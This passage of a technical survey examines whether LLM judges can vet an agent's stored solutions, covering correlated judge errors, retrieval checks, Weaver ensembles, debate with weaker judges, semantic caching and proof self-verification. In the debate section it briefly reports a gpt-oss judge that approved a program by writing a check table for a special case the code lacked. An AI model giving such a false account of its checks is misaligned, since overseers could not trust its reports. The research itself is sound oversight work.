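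The first test also depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a correlation of 0.70 with the truth when half the answers are correct. On a memory with 16 correct answers out of 300, the same judge's correlation is 0.37. Some of the low correlations in the table are therefore partly due to how few of Haiku's answers were correct, as well as to the judges' poor performance.

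Some of the results are also uncertain because there were so few correct answers. The retrieval judge demoted none of the 15 correct answers that Haiku had approved, but a judge that wrongly demotes 18% of correct answers would still have about a 5% chance of demoting none of 15. The retrieval judge ranked above the other judges in all three runs, but the runs all used the same generator and the same kind of question. The judges did not regrade the answers of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

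### Did the stronger judge know the answers?

GPT-5.4 met the capability rule, but it may also have lacked most of these facts. In the comparison table that DeepSeek published with V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 45.3% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 75.6%, so a judge with better factual recall was available.

These questions are unusually hard. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that the original questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, then partly filtered to be difficult for later models. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them when it was not encouraged to guess. A memory of its answers to them would be mostly guesses or refusals, whereas most agents store solutions to tasks they can often complete.

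GPT-5.4 is far better at maths. It scored 97.7% on a February 2026 student competition, according to *Model Drop* in the newsletter handyai. A judge can often check a maths solution by redoing a step or finding a contradiction, even if it has never seen the problem. But if it never learned the date of an obscure event, it cannot work it out.

The results on facts and maths are therefore compatible. A judge can be more capable than the generator and still fail often on the task, so its own success rate matters as well as its lead over the generator. On school maths, the stronger judge could probably solve most of the problems itself. Asadolahi and colleagues did not test a model that knew nearly all of the facts.

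### Panels that share errors

Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. The errors of the two strongest GPT judges had a correlation of 0.69. The best weighted combination of all three judges, fitted using the correct answers, correlated with the truth at only 0.42. When all three agreed, they were right 21% of the time. This figure must refer mainly to approvals, because only about 5% of the answers in the memory were correct, so a panel that rejected everything would have been right about 95% of the time. For approvals, 21% is still about four times that 5% share, so the panel provided some evidence, though far too little to trust an answer.

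All three judges came from OpenAI, so a more varied panel might have done better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

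For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise the total above about 2.6. The same formula gives about 1.2 votes for the two strongest GPT judges in the factual test.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, their verdict on the main dataset was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more correlated.

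Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and each pair has a fixed answer. The panel was right 92.7% of the time on that benchmark, against 95.5% for its best member. An owner would still need labelled examples to identify the best member.

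Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. Judges from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

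A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes it still makes are more likely to match those of a capable generator. The agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the total number of shared mistakes can fall even as the rate rises.

A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that one of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

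### How close retrieved evidence comes to an answer key

The retrieval judge was almost as good as an answer key. Among the answers Haiku had approved, it caught 123 of the 129 wrong ones without rejecting a correct one. The questions suited retrieval because the answers in SimpleQA Verified are mostly dates, names, numbers and places, which a document can state outright. Much of what agents store can't be looked up in this way. For example, a search will not usually show whether a plan for reorganising a company's private code is correct.

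Search also works less well in other tests. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, a 2026 study of when models search, used questions that the models could not answer from memory. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast answered about 83% correctly but gave no answer to about 12%. When a judge decides what to store, giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one, because the solution can stay provisional.

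Evidence can also be out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, a 2026 study of how models use search results, search raised accuracy on checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. But when open models answered questions about sports from the short extracts on the results page, 20.2% of the answers were stale, compared with one of 48 when they cited a page they had opened.

A judge may also ignore the evidence it receives. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by them. The judges often graded by what they had learned in training instead, and changing the prompt did not fix this. Ignoring a false reference might protect a store, but the same tendency would lead a judge to approve a wrong answer that both it and the generator would give, even when the judge has a correct reference.

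### What wrong memories do to later work

A wrong memory can cause new mistakes as well as repeat the old one. Asadolahi and colleagues studied this with an agent that writes SQL database queries. For each of the 1,534 questions in the BIRD benchmark, the agent retrieves the four most similar earlier questions, along with the queries it wrote for them and its own grades for those queries. It then writes, grades and stores a new query. The agent retrieves by similarity alone, but because it sees the grades, it may trust a wrong query more if it marked that query correct.

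Two equations describe this loop. Let *w* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks, *e*, rises with that share:

*e* = *e*₀ + κ*w*.

Here *e*₀ is the error rate when no trusted memory is wrong, and κ, the coupling, measures how strongly wrong memories affect new work. The judge then decides which of the new solutions to trust, and the share of wrong memories settles where

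*w* = (*e* × FPR) / (*e* × FPR + (1 − *e*) × TPR).

The right-hand side is one minus the judge's precision.

Suppose the base error rate is 40% and the judge accepts 40% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones. Without feedback, 100 tasks produce 40 wrong solutions, of which the judge accepts 16, and 60 correct ones, of which it accepts 54. So 16 of the 70 trusted memories, or about 23%, are wrong.

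At a coupling of 0.38, the value the researchers measured for the SQL agent, having 23% of trusted memories wrong raises the error rate from 40% to 48.7%. The wrong share of new trusted memories then rises to about 30%, which raises the error rate again. The wrong share eventually settles at about 33%, and the agent fails on about 53% of its tasks. A strong enough coupling could fill the trusted memory entirely with wrong solutions, but the SQL agent's coupling was well below that level.

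The SQL agent's self-grader accepted 90% of correct queries but also 76% of wrong ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that a query was correct. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the four queries it retrieved was a wrong one marked as correct, and on 61% when all four were. From these measurements, the equations predict that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, close to the observed 42%. Without feedback, they predict only 28%. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop increased the errors.

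However, the agent without any memory failed on 47.6% of the questions. With that error rate and the same self-grader, the second equation gives a wrong share of 43% without any feedback. The close match is therefore weak evidence that wrong memories caused more mistakes. Questions that resemble earlier successes are probably easier to begin with, so 32% may be too low a base rate. The link between wrong memories and new failures held within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but questions at the same level can still differ a lot.

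### Correcting the SQL memory

The test of a correction provides better evidence, because it changes the grades while keeping the agent and the questions the same. The researchers used three checks that need neither an answer key nor another model. They lowered a query's grade if any of these applied:

- The query failed, timed out or gave different results when run twice.
- It returned nothing, or only blank values, for a question that expects an answer.
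- It searched for a name that was not in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied the name from a retrieved query.

The checks missed many wrong queries, but about 90% of those they flagged were wrong. Flagging helps on average if this precision exceeds

*h* / (*g* + *h*),

where *g* is the benefit of demoting a wrong memory and *h* is the harm of demoting a correct one. If the two are equal, precision must exceed 50%. If a wrong memory does five times as much harm as losing a correct one, anything above about 17% is enough.

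With the correction, the agent answered 56.9% of questions correctly, compared with 54.0% with self-graded memory and 52.4% with no memory. The corrected memory did better than the self-graded memory in both question orders tested, by 1.9 and 3.9 percentage points. The confidence interval for the gain excluded zero in both, but two orders are too few to show how much the gain varies with order.

Even the uncorrected memory worked better than no memory, so a store can contain many wrong solutions and still be useful. The comparison shows that running a query can expose mistakes that self-grading misses. It did not include a stronger model as judge, so it does not show whether one would have found those mistakes by reading the query.

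### Lessons written from luck

A sound decision can fail by chance, so knowing whether an attempt succeeded does not guarantee a good lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 simulated tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same. One had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the other in 50–70%.

In each run, an agent chose one of two tools and then succeeded or failed. A model read the record of one run and wrote a lesson from it, following instructions taken from ReasoningBank with small changes. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It saw the lesson, the previous result and the full success record of both tools, so it had enough information to notice bad advice.

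When the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the lesson had almost no effect. The models chose that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. This is sensible advice for recovering from a failure, but the fresh session applied it to the next run and started with the worse tool. The record showed 309 successes in 365 runs for the better tool and 196 for the other. A judge that checked only whether the lesson was reasonable might well have approved it.

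After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment cannot show whether the better models wrote better lessons or were better at ignoring bad ones.

Some of the switches to the worse tool may have been reasonable caution. The lessons raised the rate of worse choices by about 18 percentage points in the half of the task records where a recent failure could have meant that the tool was broken. The increase was about 4 points in the other half, where failures were described as independent one-off events.

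ReasoningBank gives the model separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, which may encourage it to find fault with a sound decision. Having it first judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both outcomes, and letting the model say that nothing needs to change, reduced them to 3.1%. Nakayashiki did not test either change on a tool that had really broken, where the agent should learn from the failure.

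## Weaker judges that work: ensembles, debate and specialised training

Even strong judges failed on obscure facts, but on other tasks, judges smaller or weaker than the generator have raised its accuracy. These judges usually had additional support, such as training for the task, votes from other judges, or a critic's output identifying what to check.

### Small judges for school maths

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the GSM8K problems and a method for training judges to check solutions to them. The researchers trained a GPT-3 model, the generator, to solve the problems and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained a second model, the judge, to predict which solutions had reached the correct answer. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the judge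 scored highest. This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times as large.

The judge was normally the same size as the generator. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small judge did much better than a small generator with a large judge. A judge much smaller than the generator was still very useful. They suggest that the judges often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

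Such shortcuts become risky when a system searches for something the judge will approve. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the judge chose from more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to larger sets being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the judge rates highly. An agent that keeps trying until its judge approves runs the same risk.

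In contrast, *TinyGSM* (2023) found that judge size mattered more than generator size on the same problems. A generator with 125 million parameters and a judge with 1.3 billion solved 76.1%, compared with 71.7% with the sizes swapped. Generator size mattered less there because the larger generator was only about 6 points better than the smaller one without a judge. The 1.3-billion-parameter generator reached 78.1% with a 350-million-parameter judge, even though that judge had learned from a smaller model's solutions.

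Both papers measure the accuracy of the whole system, which a better generator raises directly. They show that a small judge can help a larger generator, but not that it judges as well as a large judge.

### Combining 33 unreliable judges

The gap between producing a correct answer and picking it out can be large. *Weaver*, a blog post by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen about their research, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, at least one answer was correct for 82.8% of the questions, but the most common answer was correct for only 45.5%.

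The gap is partly due to the multiple-choice format. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right on 28.3% of its first attempts, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but at least one of its 100 attempts was correct on 95.2% of the questions. On MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, the gap for the 70B model was about 16 points.

Weaver tries to close the gap by combining many judges. Some are language models that answer yes or no, and others are reward models, which are trained to score how good a response is. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe four steps:

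1. Weaver puts the scores on one scale by setting each judge's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. It then turns them into yes or no votes, using a threshold chosen on a few labelled questions.
2. It drops judges that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. If 20–80% of the answers are correct, any judge whose acceptance rate falls outside that range goes. On harder sets Weaver drops only judges that accept too much, and on easier sets only those that accept too little.
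3. It estimates the true and false positive rates of the remaining judges from how often they agree with one another.
4. It weights the votes. Starting from the prior odds that an answer is correct, it multiplies by TPR / FPR for each yes and by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) for each no. The answer with the highest odds wins.

The third step needs labels only to estimate *p*, the share of answers that are correct. If judges A and B make independent errors, the share of answers that both accept is

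*p* × TPR(A) × TPR(B) + (1 − *p*) × FPR(A) × FPR(B).

Suppose half the answers are correct and three judges each accept half of all answers. Judges A and B accept 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while judge C votes at random. A and B will jointly accept 34% of the answers, but A and C will jointly accept only 25%, the rate expected by chance. The extra agreement shows that A's and B's votes are related to correctness, but it would also appear if both were systematically wrong, so Weaver has to assume that most judges do better than chance.

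### What happens when the judges share errors

The equation requires the judges' votes to be independent among the correct answers and also among the wrong ones, meaning that within each group, one judge's vote does not help to predict another's. If judge B were a copy of A, they would accept the same 50% of the answers. The equation would then imply that both are perfect, although each accepts 20% of the wrong answers.

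Shared errors therefore raise the judges' estimated reliability, and the odds in the fourth step are too high. This matters less when a system only has to choose the best of several answers, because the ranking may not change. But a storage gate that compares the odds with a threshold would accept too many wrong solutions.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the judges' scores. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because accurate judges should give similar scores to the same answers. Such a low correlation may mean that many of the judges' scores barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. They also found that each additional judge helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Shared errors were also the main problem with the panels that failed on facts and on sentence pairs.

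### How well the ensemble did

The table compares Weaver with simpler ways of choosing among the 70B model's answers, and with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025. The GPQA figures differ slightly from those in the blog post.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU, college level | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
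| Majority of 100 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini, one answer | 94.4% | 74.0% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Perfect choice among 100 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver slightly outscored o3-mini on average, but it needed 100 answers to each question and more than 30 judges to evaluate them. Weighting the judges was essential, as a plain average of the ten reward models ranked highest on RewardBench scored 69.1%, less than the majority vote. Dropping poor judges helped most on GPQA, where it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 72.7% in a separate test.

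A single judge can do as well if the owner knows which one to choose. On MATH-500, the best reward model scored 94.4%, but identifying it required an answer key. The top-ranked reward model on RewardBench scored 78.2%, about the same as taking the first answer. A general ranking of judges was no more useful for choosing a judge here than a general ranking of solvers.

These results only partly contradict the capability rule. Weaver's judges are weak in that they are unreliable, but many are as large as the generator, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models tested include QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that probably solves maths problems better than Llama 3.3 70B. A fairer test used Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and only judges with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Average accuracy was 57.2% with majority voting and 70.0% with Weaver, still far below the 97.4% that perfect selection would have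 achieved.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single small model to imitate the ensemble's scores. It has about 400 million parameters, less than 1% of the 70B generator's size. It takes a question and an answer as input and returns only a score, so it cannot solve problems itself. To judge well, it needed many training examples of the same kind of question. After training on 80% of the GPQA data, it scored 71.8%, against 73.2% for the full ensemble. After training on 5%, it scored 42.6%, no better than taking the first answer.

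### Debate: giving the judge something specific to check

A weaker judge may also do better if another model points out a possible mistake. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), where a weaker model judged a strong model's solutions to programming problems from CodeContests+ and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

In the consultancy condition, the judge received only the strong model's defence of its own solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic. It independently assessed whether the solution was correct and argued for its conclusion.

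The researchers measured the verdicts by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for approvals (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) with the equivalent score for rejections. When half the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right half the time but has a macro-F1 of 33%. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the claims for itself.

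| Strong model / judge | Task | Share solved alone | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b / 20b | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
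| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gap in solving ability within each pair does not explain where debate worked. The Gemini pair had a gap of 50 points and gained a lot. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair both had a gap of 9 points, but only the Qwen pair gained. Having a strong model that was better at judging than at solving was not enough either, since this was true of all five pairs.

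Elasky and colleagues instead give two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

One programming task asked for a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when all the other points are attached directly to the root, but the solution ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and approved the solution. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5 and rejected the solution.

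In a similar case, the gpt-oss judge approved a program even though the critic had correctly reported that it failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled this as a special case, but the code contained no such case.

The Gemini pair and the larger Qwen pair improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions, which matters most for a store, while the Claude pair improved mainly by accepting more correct ones. In the three pairs that gained, verdicts after the critic's first message matched those after a full debate in 94–99% of cases, so a single critique would be enough.

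The gains may overstate how much a critic would help an ordinary gate, where the judge reads the solution without a one-sided defence. The original prompt also told the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct solutions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain was smaller but still statistically significant. Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule.

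Debate still needs a capable model, because the critic is as strong as the generator. If the critic is the better judge, an owner could use its verdict directly. The reason to keep a separate judge is that the critic, as a copy of the generator, may share its errors or argue persuasively for a wrong view. A weaker judge can guard against this only when it can test the critic's claim, for example by running the solution on an input the critic says it fails. In pilot debates on maths, models often reached the right answer through faulty steps, so finding a bad step did not show that the answer was wrong.

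### Deciding whether an old answer fits a new question

Some stores need a judge only to decide whether a stored answer fits a new question. A semantic cache, for example, stores questions with their answers and reuses an answer when a new question is similar enough. But similar questions can need different answers. "How do I pause my subscription?" is close to "How do I cancel my subscription?", and the judge has to notice the difference. It does not need to know how to pause or cancel a subscription to do this.

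*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, a caching method developed at Apple. It uses two stores. One holds answers that a larger model or people prepared and reviewed in advance, and the other collects new answers as requests arrive. If a new question is very close to one in the reviewed store, the system returns the reviewed answer. Otherwise it looks in the second store, and generates an answer if it finds nothing suitable there.

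Krites adds a check in the background. When the closest reviewed question falls short of the similarity threshold, a language model judges whether the reviewed answer would still suit the new question. If the judge approves, Krites saves that answer in the second store under the new wording, and later users who ask the same thing receive it. The user whose question prompted the check already has an answer, so a wrong approval affects only later requests.

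In simulations, this raised the share of requests served with reviewed answers from 8.2% to 19.4% for chat and from 2.2% to 8.6% for web searches. But the simulated judge was perfect because it used the benchmark's labels. The researchers also set the minimum similarity for a check to zero, so nearly every question without a close reviewed match went to the judge. Based on the starting shares above, that is about 92% of chat requests and 98% of searches, before removing repeats.

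In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 pairs of questions that fell below the threshold. A judge with this record could still be wrong nearly 5% of the time, and the effect of its errors depends on how many of the pairs really match. Singh, Wang and colleagues estimate that wrong approvals add at most

ε × *p*(promoted)

to the error rate, where ε is the judge's false approval rate and *p*(promoted) is the share of requests that receive a promoted answer.

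This limit is correct only if ε is the share of approved answers that are wrong, and if wrong answers are not reused more often than right ones. It fails if ε is the false positive rate. For example, if the old answer suits 10 of 100 new questions, and the judge approves it for all 10 and for 5% of the other 90, the judge approves about 4.5 unsuitable answers, so 31% of promoted answers are wrong. Promoted answers served about 11% of chat requests in the simulation, so about 3.5% of requests would get a wrong answer, not the 0.6% the formula gives with ε at 5%.

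### Training a small judge on its own hard cases

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) replaced the perfect judge with a real one that decided before the user received an answer. The cache reused an answer without a check if the similarity was 0.97 or more. If the similarity was lower but still above a minimum, set between 0.80 and 0.95, the judge decided whether to reuse the answer.

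With a perfect judge, the cache could answer up to 21 percentage points more of the chat requests and 28 points more of the searches than with a plain similarity threshold at the same error rate. The real judge was a small model trained to rank web search results. Like the model that imitated Weaver, it returns a score and cannot answer questions.

Xin and Abouelseoud then trained this judge on earlier requests from each dataset and tested it on later ones. The third dataset consists of questions from Quora. AUC is another name for AUROC. The last two columns show the best gain over the similarity threshold, with the judge's cutoff chosen on earlier requests.

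| Dataset | AUC before training | AUC after | Best gain before | Best gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.72 | 0.88 | +3.1 points | +6.9 points |
| Search | 0.60 | 0.71 | none | +2.3 points |
| Quora | 0.63 | 0.74 | none | +0.9 points |

Before training, the judge did worse than the plain threshold at five of six settings on the search data, but after training it did better at all 18 settings across the three datasets. Using a larger untrained model was no substitute for this training. Of the two tested, one had twice as many layers and the other had learned from a wider range of search tasks, but their AUCs were within 0.03 of the small judge's.

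Both were the same type of small scoring model, so the study does not show that a large language model would need special training. Claude's result in the Krites test suggests it might not. A small judge is much cheaper to run, though. Each check took about 33 milliseconds, and the average over all requests was 9 to 19 milliseconds because many needed no check. Xin sells a service based on the method.

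The training examples need labels, which a company would have to collect from audits or user feedback. On the search data, training on 500 examples or fewer made the judge worse, and training began to help at 1,000. Training still helped somewhat on the three datasets when up to about 30% of the labels were randomly wrong. Errors in real user feedback may do more harm, because they are unlikely to be random.

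The benchmark labels contain errors. One person checked a sample without seeing the labels, and the researchers estimate from this that 81–88% of the most similar matches labelled wrong were in fact reusable. The absolute error rates are therefore too high, although comparisons at the same error rate hardly changed after a correction. The labels also record only whether two questions belong together, so a judge trained on such labels can approve a wrong stored answer for every rewording of the question.

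Training can also make a judge worse when the requests change. In customer-support messages sent to the cable company Comcast over several years, old answers suited 1.0% of the borderline cases in the training period but 5.2% in the later test period. Training lowered the judge's AUC from 0.86 to 0.68. With support messages to Amazon, where the share stayed between 1.0% and 1.5%, training raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.72.

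A simple statistical test on the share of suitable answers detected the change at Comcast and raised no alarm for Amazon. It needs only fresh labels, so an owner can run it without retraining the judge. At Comcast, it raised the alarm only about 60% of the way through the test period. By then, the cache would have handled hundreds of borderline cases with a judge that training had made worse.

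## Mathematical proofs: checking the strongest models without a stronger one

Training or a critic's help can make a weaker judge useful, but most people who follow the capability rule would look for a stronger one. No stronger judge exists for the most capable model available. Its owner can have it judge its own solutions, use another model of about equal ability, or use a check that works equally well regardless of what wrote the solution. Researchers have tried all three on mathematical proofs.

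A proof is harder to judge than a maths problem with a numerical answer because it has no final number to compare with an answer key, and it can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. Plain self-critique had already failed on simpler work. GPT-4 scored lower on three of four sets of puzzles when it critiqued its own answers.

### Five passes in a row

The simplest successful system uses one commercial model for everything. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied it to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. It works as follows:

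1. The model writes a solution. The prompt tells it to justify every step and to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. The model reviews and improves the solution. This mainly gives it more room to think, since Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 tokens on the first step.
3. In response to a separate prompt, the model checks the solution line by line and lists the faults. It sorts them into critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the support is incomplete. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
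4. Optionally, the model goes through the list and removes faults that are not real.
5. The model revises the solution and returns to the third step.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times out of five. It gives up if the check keeps finding serious faults.

The system solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new maths contests, had earlier tested the same models by having each write 32 solutions per problem and choose one for human grading. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. The results are only loosely comparable, because Huang and Yang ran their system several times and offered the full proofs as evidence instead of independent grades. But MathArena later ran their code on a contest for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would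 have placed it third among 434 human participants.

Huang and Yang did not measure how often their judge passes a flawed proof. In their experience it seldom misses a critical error, and running it again usually catches one that it missed. However, as with PriceCheck's fresh solutions, repetition helps less when a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### A judge trained on graded proofs

DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs, including its own (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The company's proof generator had tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate judge easily found faults in them.

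To train that judge, they collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The judge read each proof without a reference solution, listed its faults and gave a score. Its reward was one minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

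This reward gives full marks to a judge that assigns a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, using experts' ratings of the first judge's reports, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, because the second judge supplied those ratings and the first was trained to increase them.

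The generator had to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, in the same format as the judge's reports. Its reward was

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of the self-assessment).

The first judge scores the proof. Accuracy is one minus the difference between that score and the one the generator gave itself, and quality is the second judge's rating. The table shows the reward when quality is 1, the maximum.

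| Judge's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting that a proof has failed earns more than claiming success, but finding and fixing the fault earns far more than either.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the judge needed new training examples. The researchers ran the first judge on each new proof many times and used the second judge to confirm the faults it reported. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or a 1 if no real fault was found. The researchers sent doubtful cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say that the labels matched expert opinion well in spot checks. The risk is that a proof with an error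 neither judge can detect is labelled "correct", and the next judge is then trained to accept that error.

### What self-checking added

The finished system is a single model that both writes and judges proofs. On each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, it wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it until it gave the proof full marks or had made seven revisions. Average scores rose substantially with more allowed revisions. When the model used its own scores to pick the best of 32 proofs, the chosen proof also scored much higher than average. However, DeepSeek's own judge graded these proofs, so the result shows that the model had learned to meet that judge's standard.

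Experts graded the contest results, which took far more computation to produce. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight reports from its checks, favoring reports that had found faults. It then wrote a revision for each pair. It stopped after 16 rounds or when one proof passed all 64 checks.

The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human scored 90. All 20 correct solutions passed the 64 checks, and on the other four problems the model usually found the real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that its approval is informative, but the sample is small. Even if no flawed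 proof passed, with only 20 accepted proofs the true error rate among them could still be as high as about 14%.

### Training, repetition and a detailed standard

Both systems differ from GPT-4's failed self-critique in several ways at once. They give the judge a detailed standard, repeat the check, and use much more computation for revision. DeepSeek also trained on graded proofs. Huang and Yang succeeded without such training, but the commercial models they used were far stronger than GPT-4.

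Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured some of these ingredients separately in *AdvancedMathBench*. They started with an open 35-billion-parameter model and tested each version on 94 proofs held out of its training.

| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 35B model | 76.1% | 48.4% | 1.6 |
| Trained on experts' verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 27.9% | 2.4 |
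| With more flawed and repaired proofs in training | 81.4% | 23.0% | 3.5 |
| Same judge, eight passes out of eight required | 79.4% | 15.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort | 63.2% | 20.0% | 3.2 |

Training brought most of the improvement. As at DeepSeek, rewarding the judge for its reasons as well as its verdict also helped. When the judge was rewarded for its verdict alone, its false positive rate was 32.7%.

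Running the check eight times provided little new evidence because the judge mostly repeated its earlier verdict. If each check were independent and had the same error rates on every proof, fewer than one in 100,000 flawed proofs and only 19% of valid ones would have passed all eight. Instead, 15% of flawed proofs and 79.4% of valid ones passed.

After training, the model judged proofs better than GPT-5.5, although before training it had proved only 27.0% of the undergraduate problems and GPT-5.5 had proved 64.5%. An owner without a stronger judge might therefore train a weaker model to judge proofs. The test was small, though, and the training included other proofs of problems from the same benchmark, so the judge may do worse on unfamiliar problems.

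### How many flawed proofs get through

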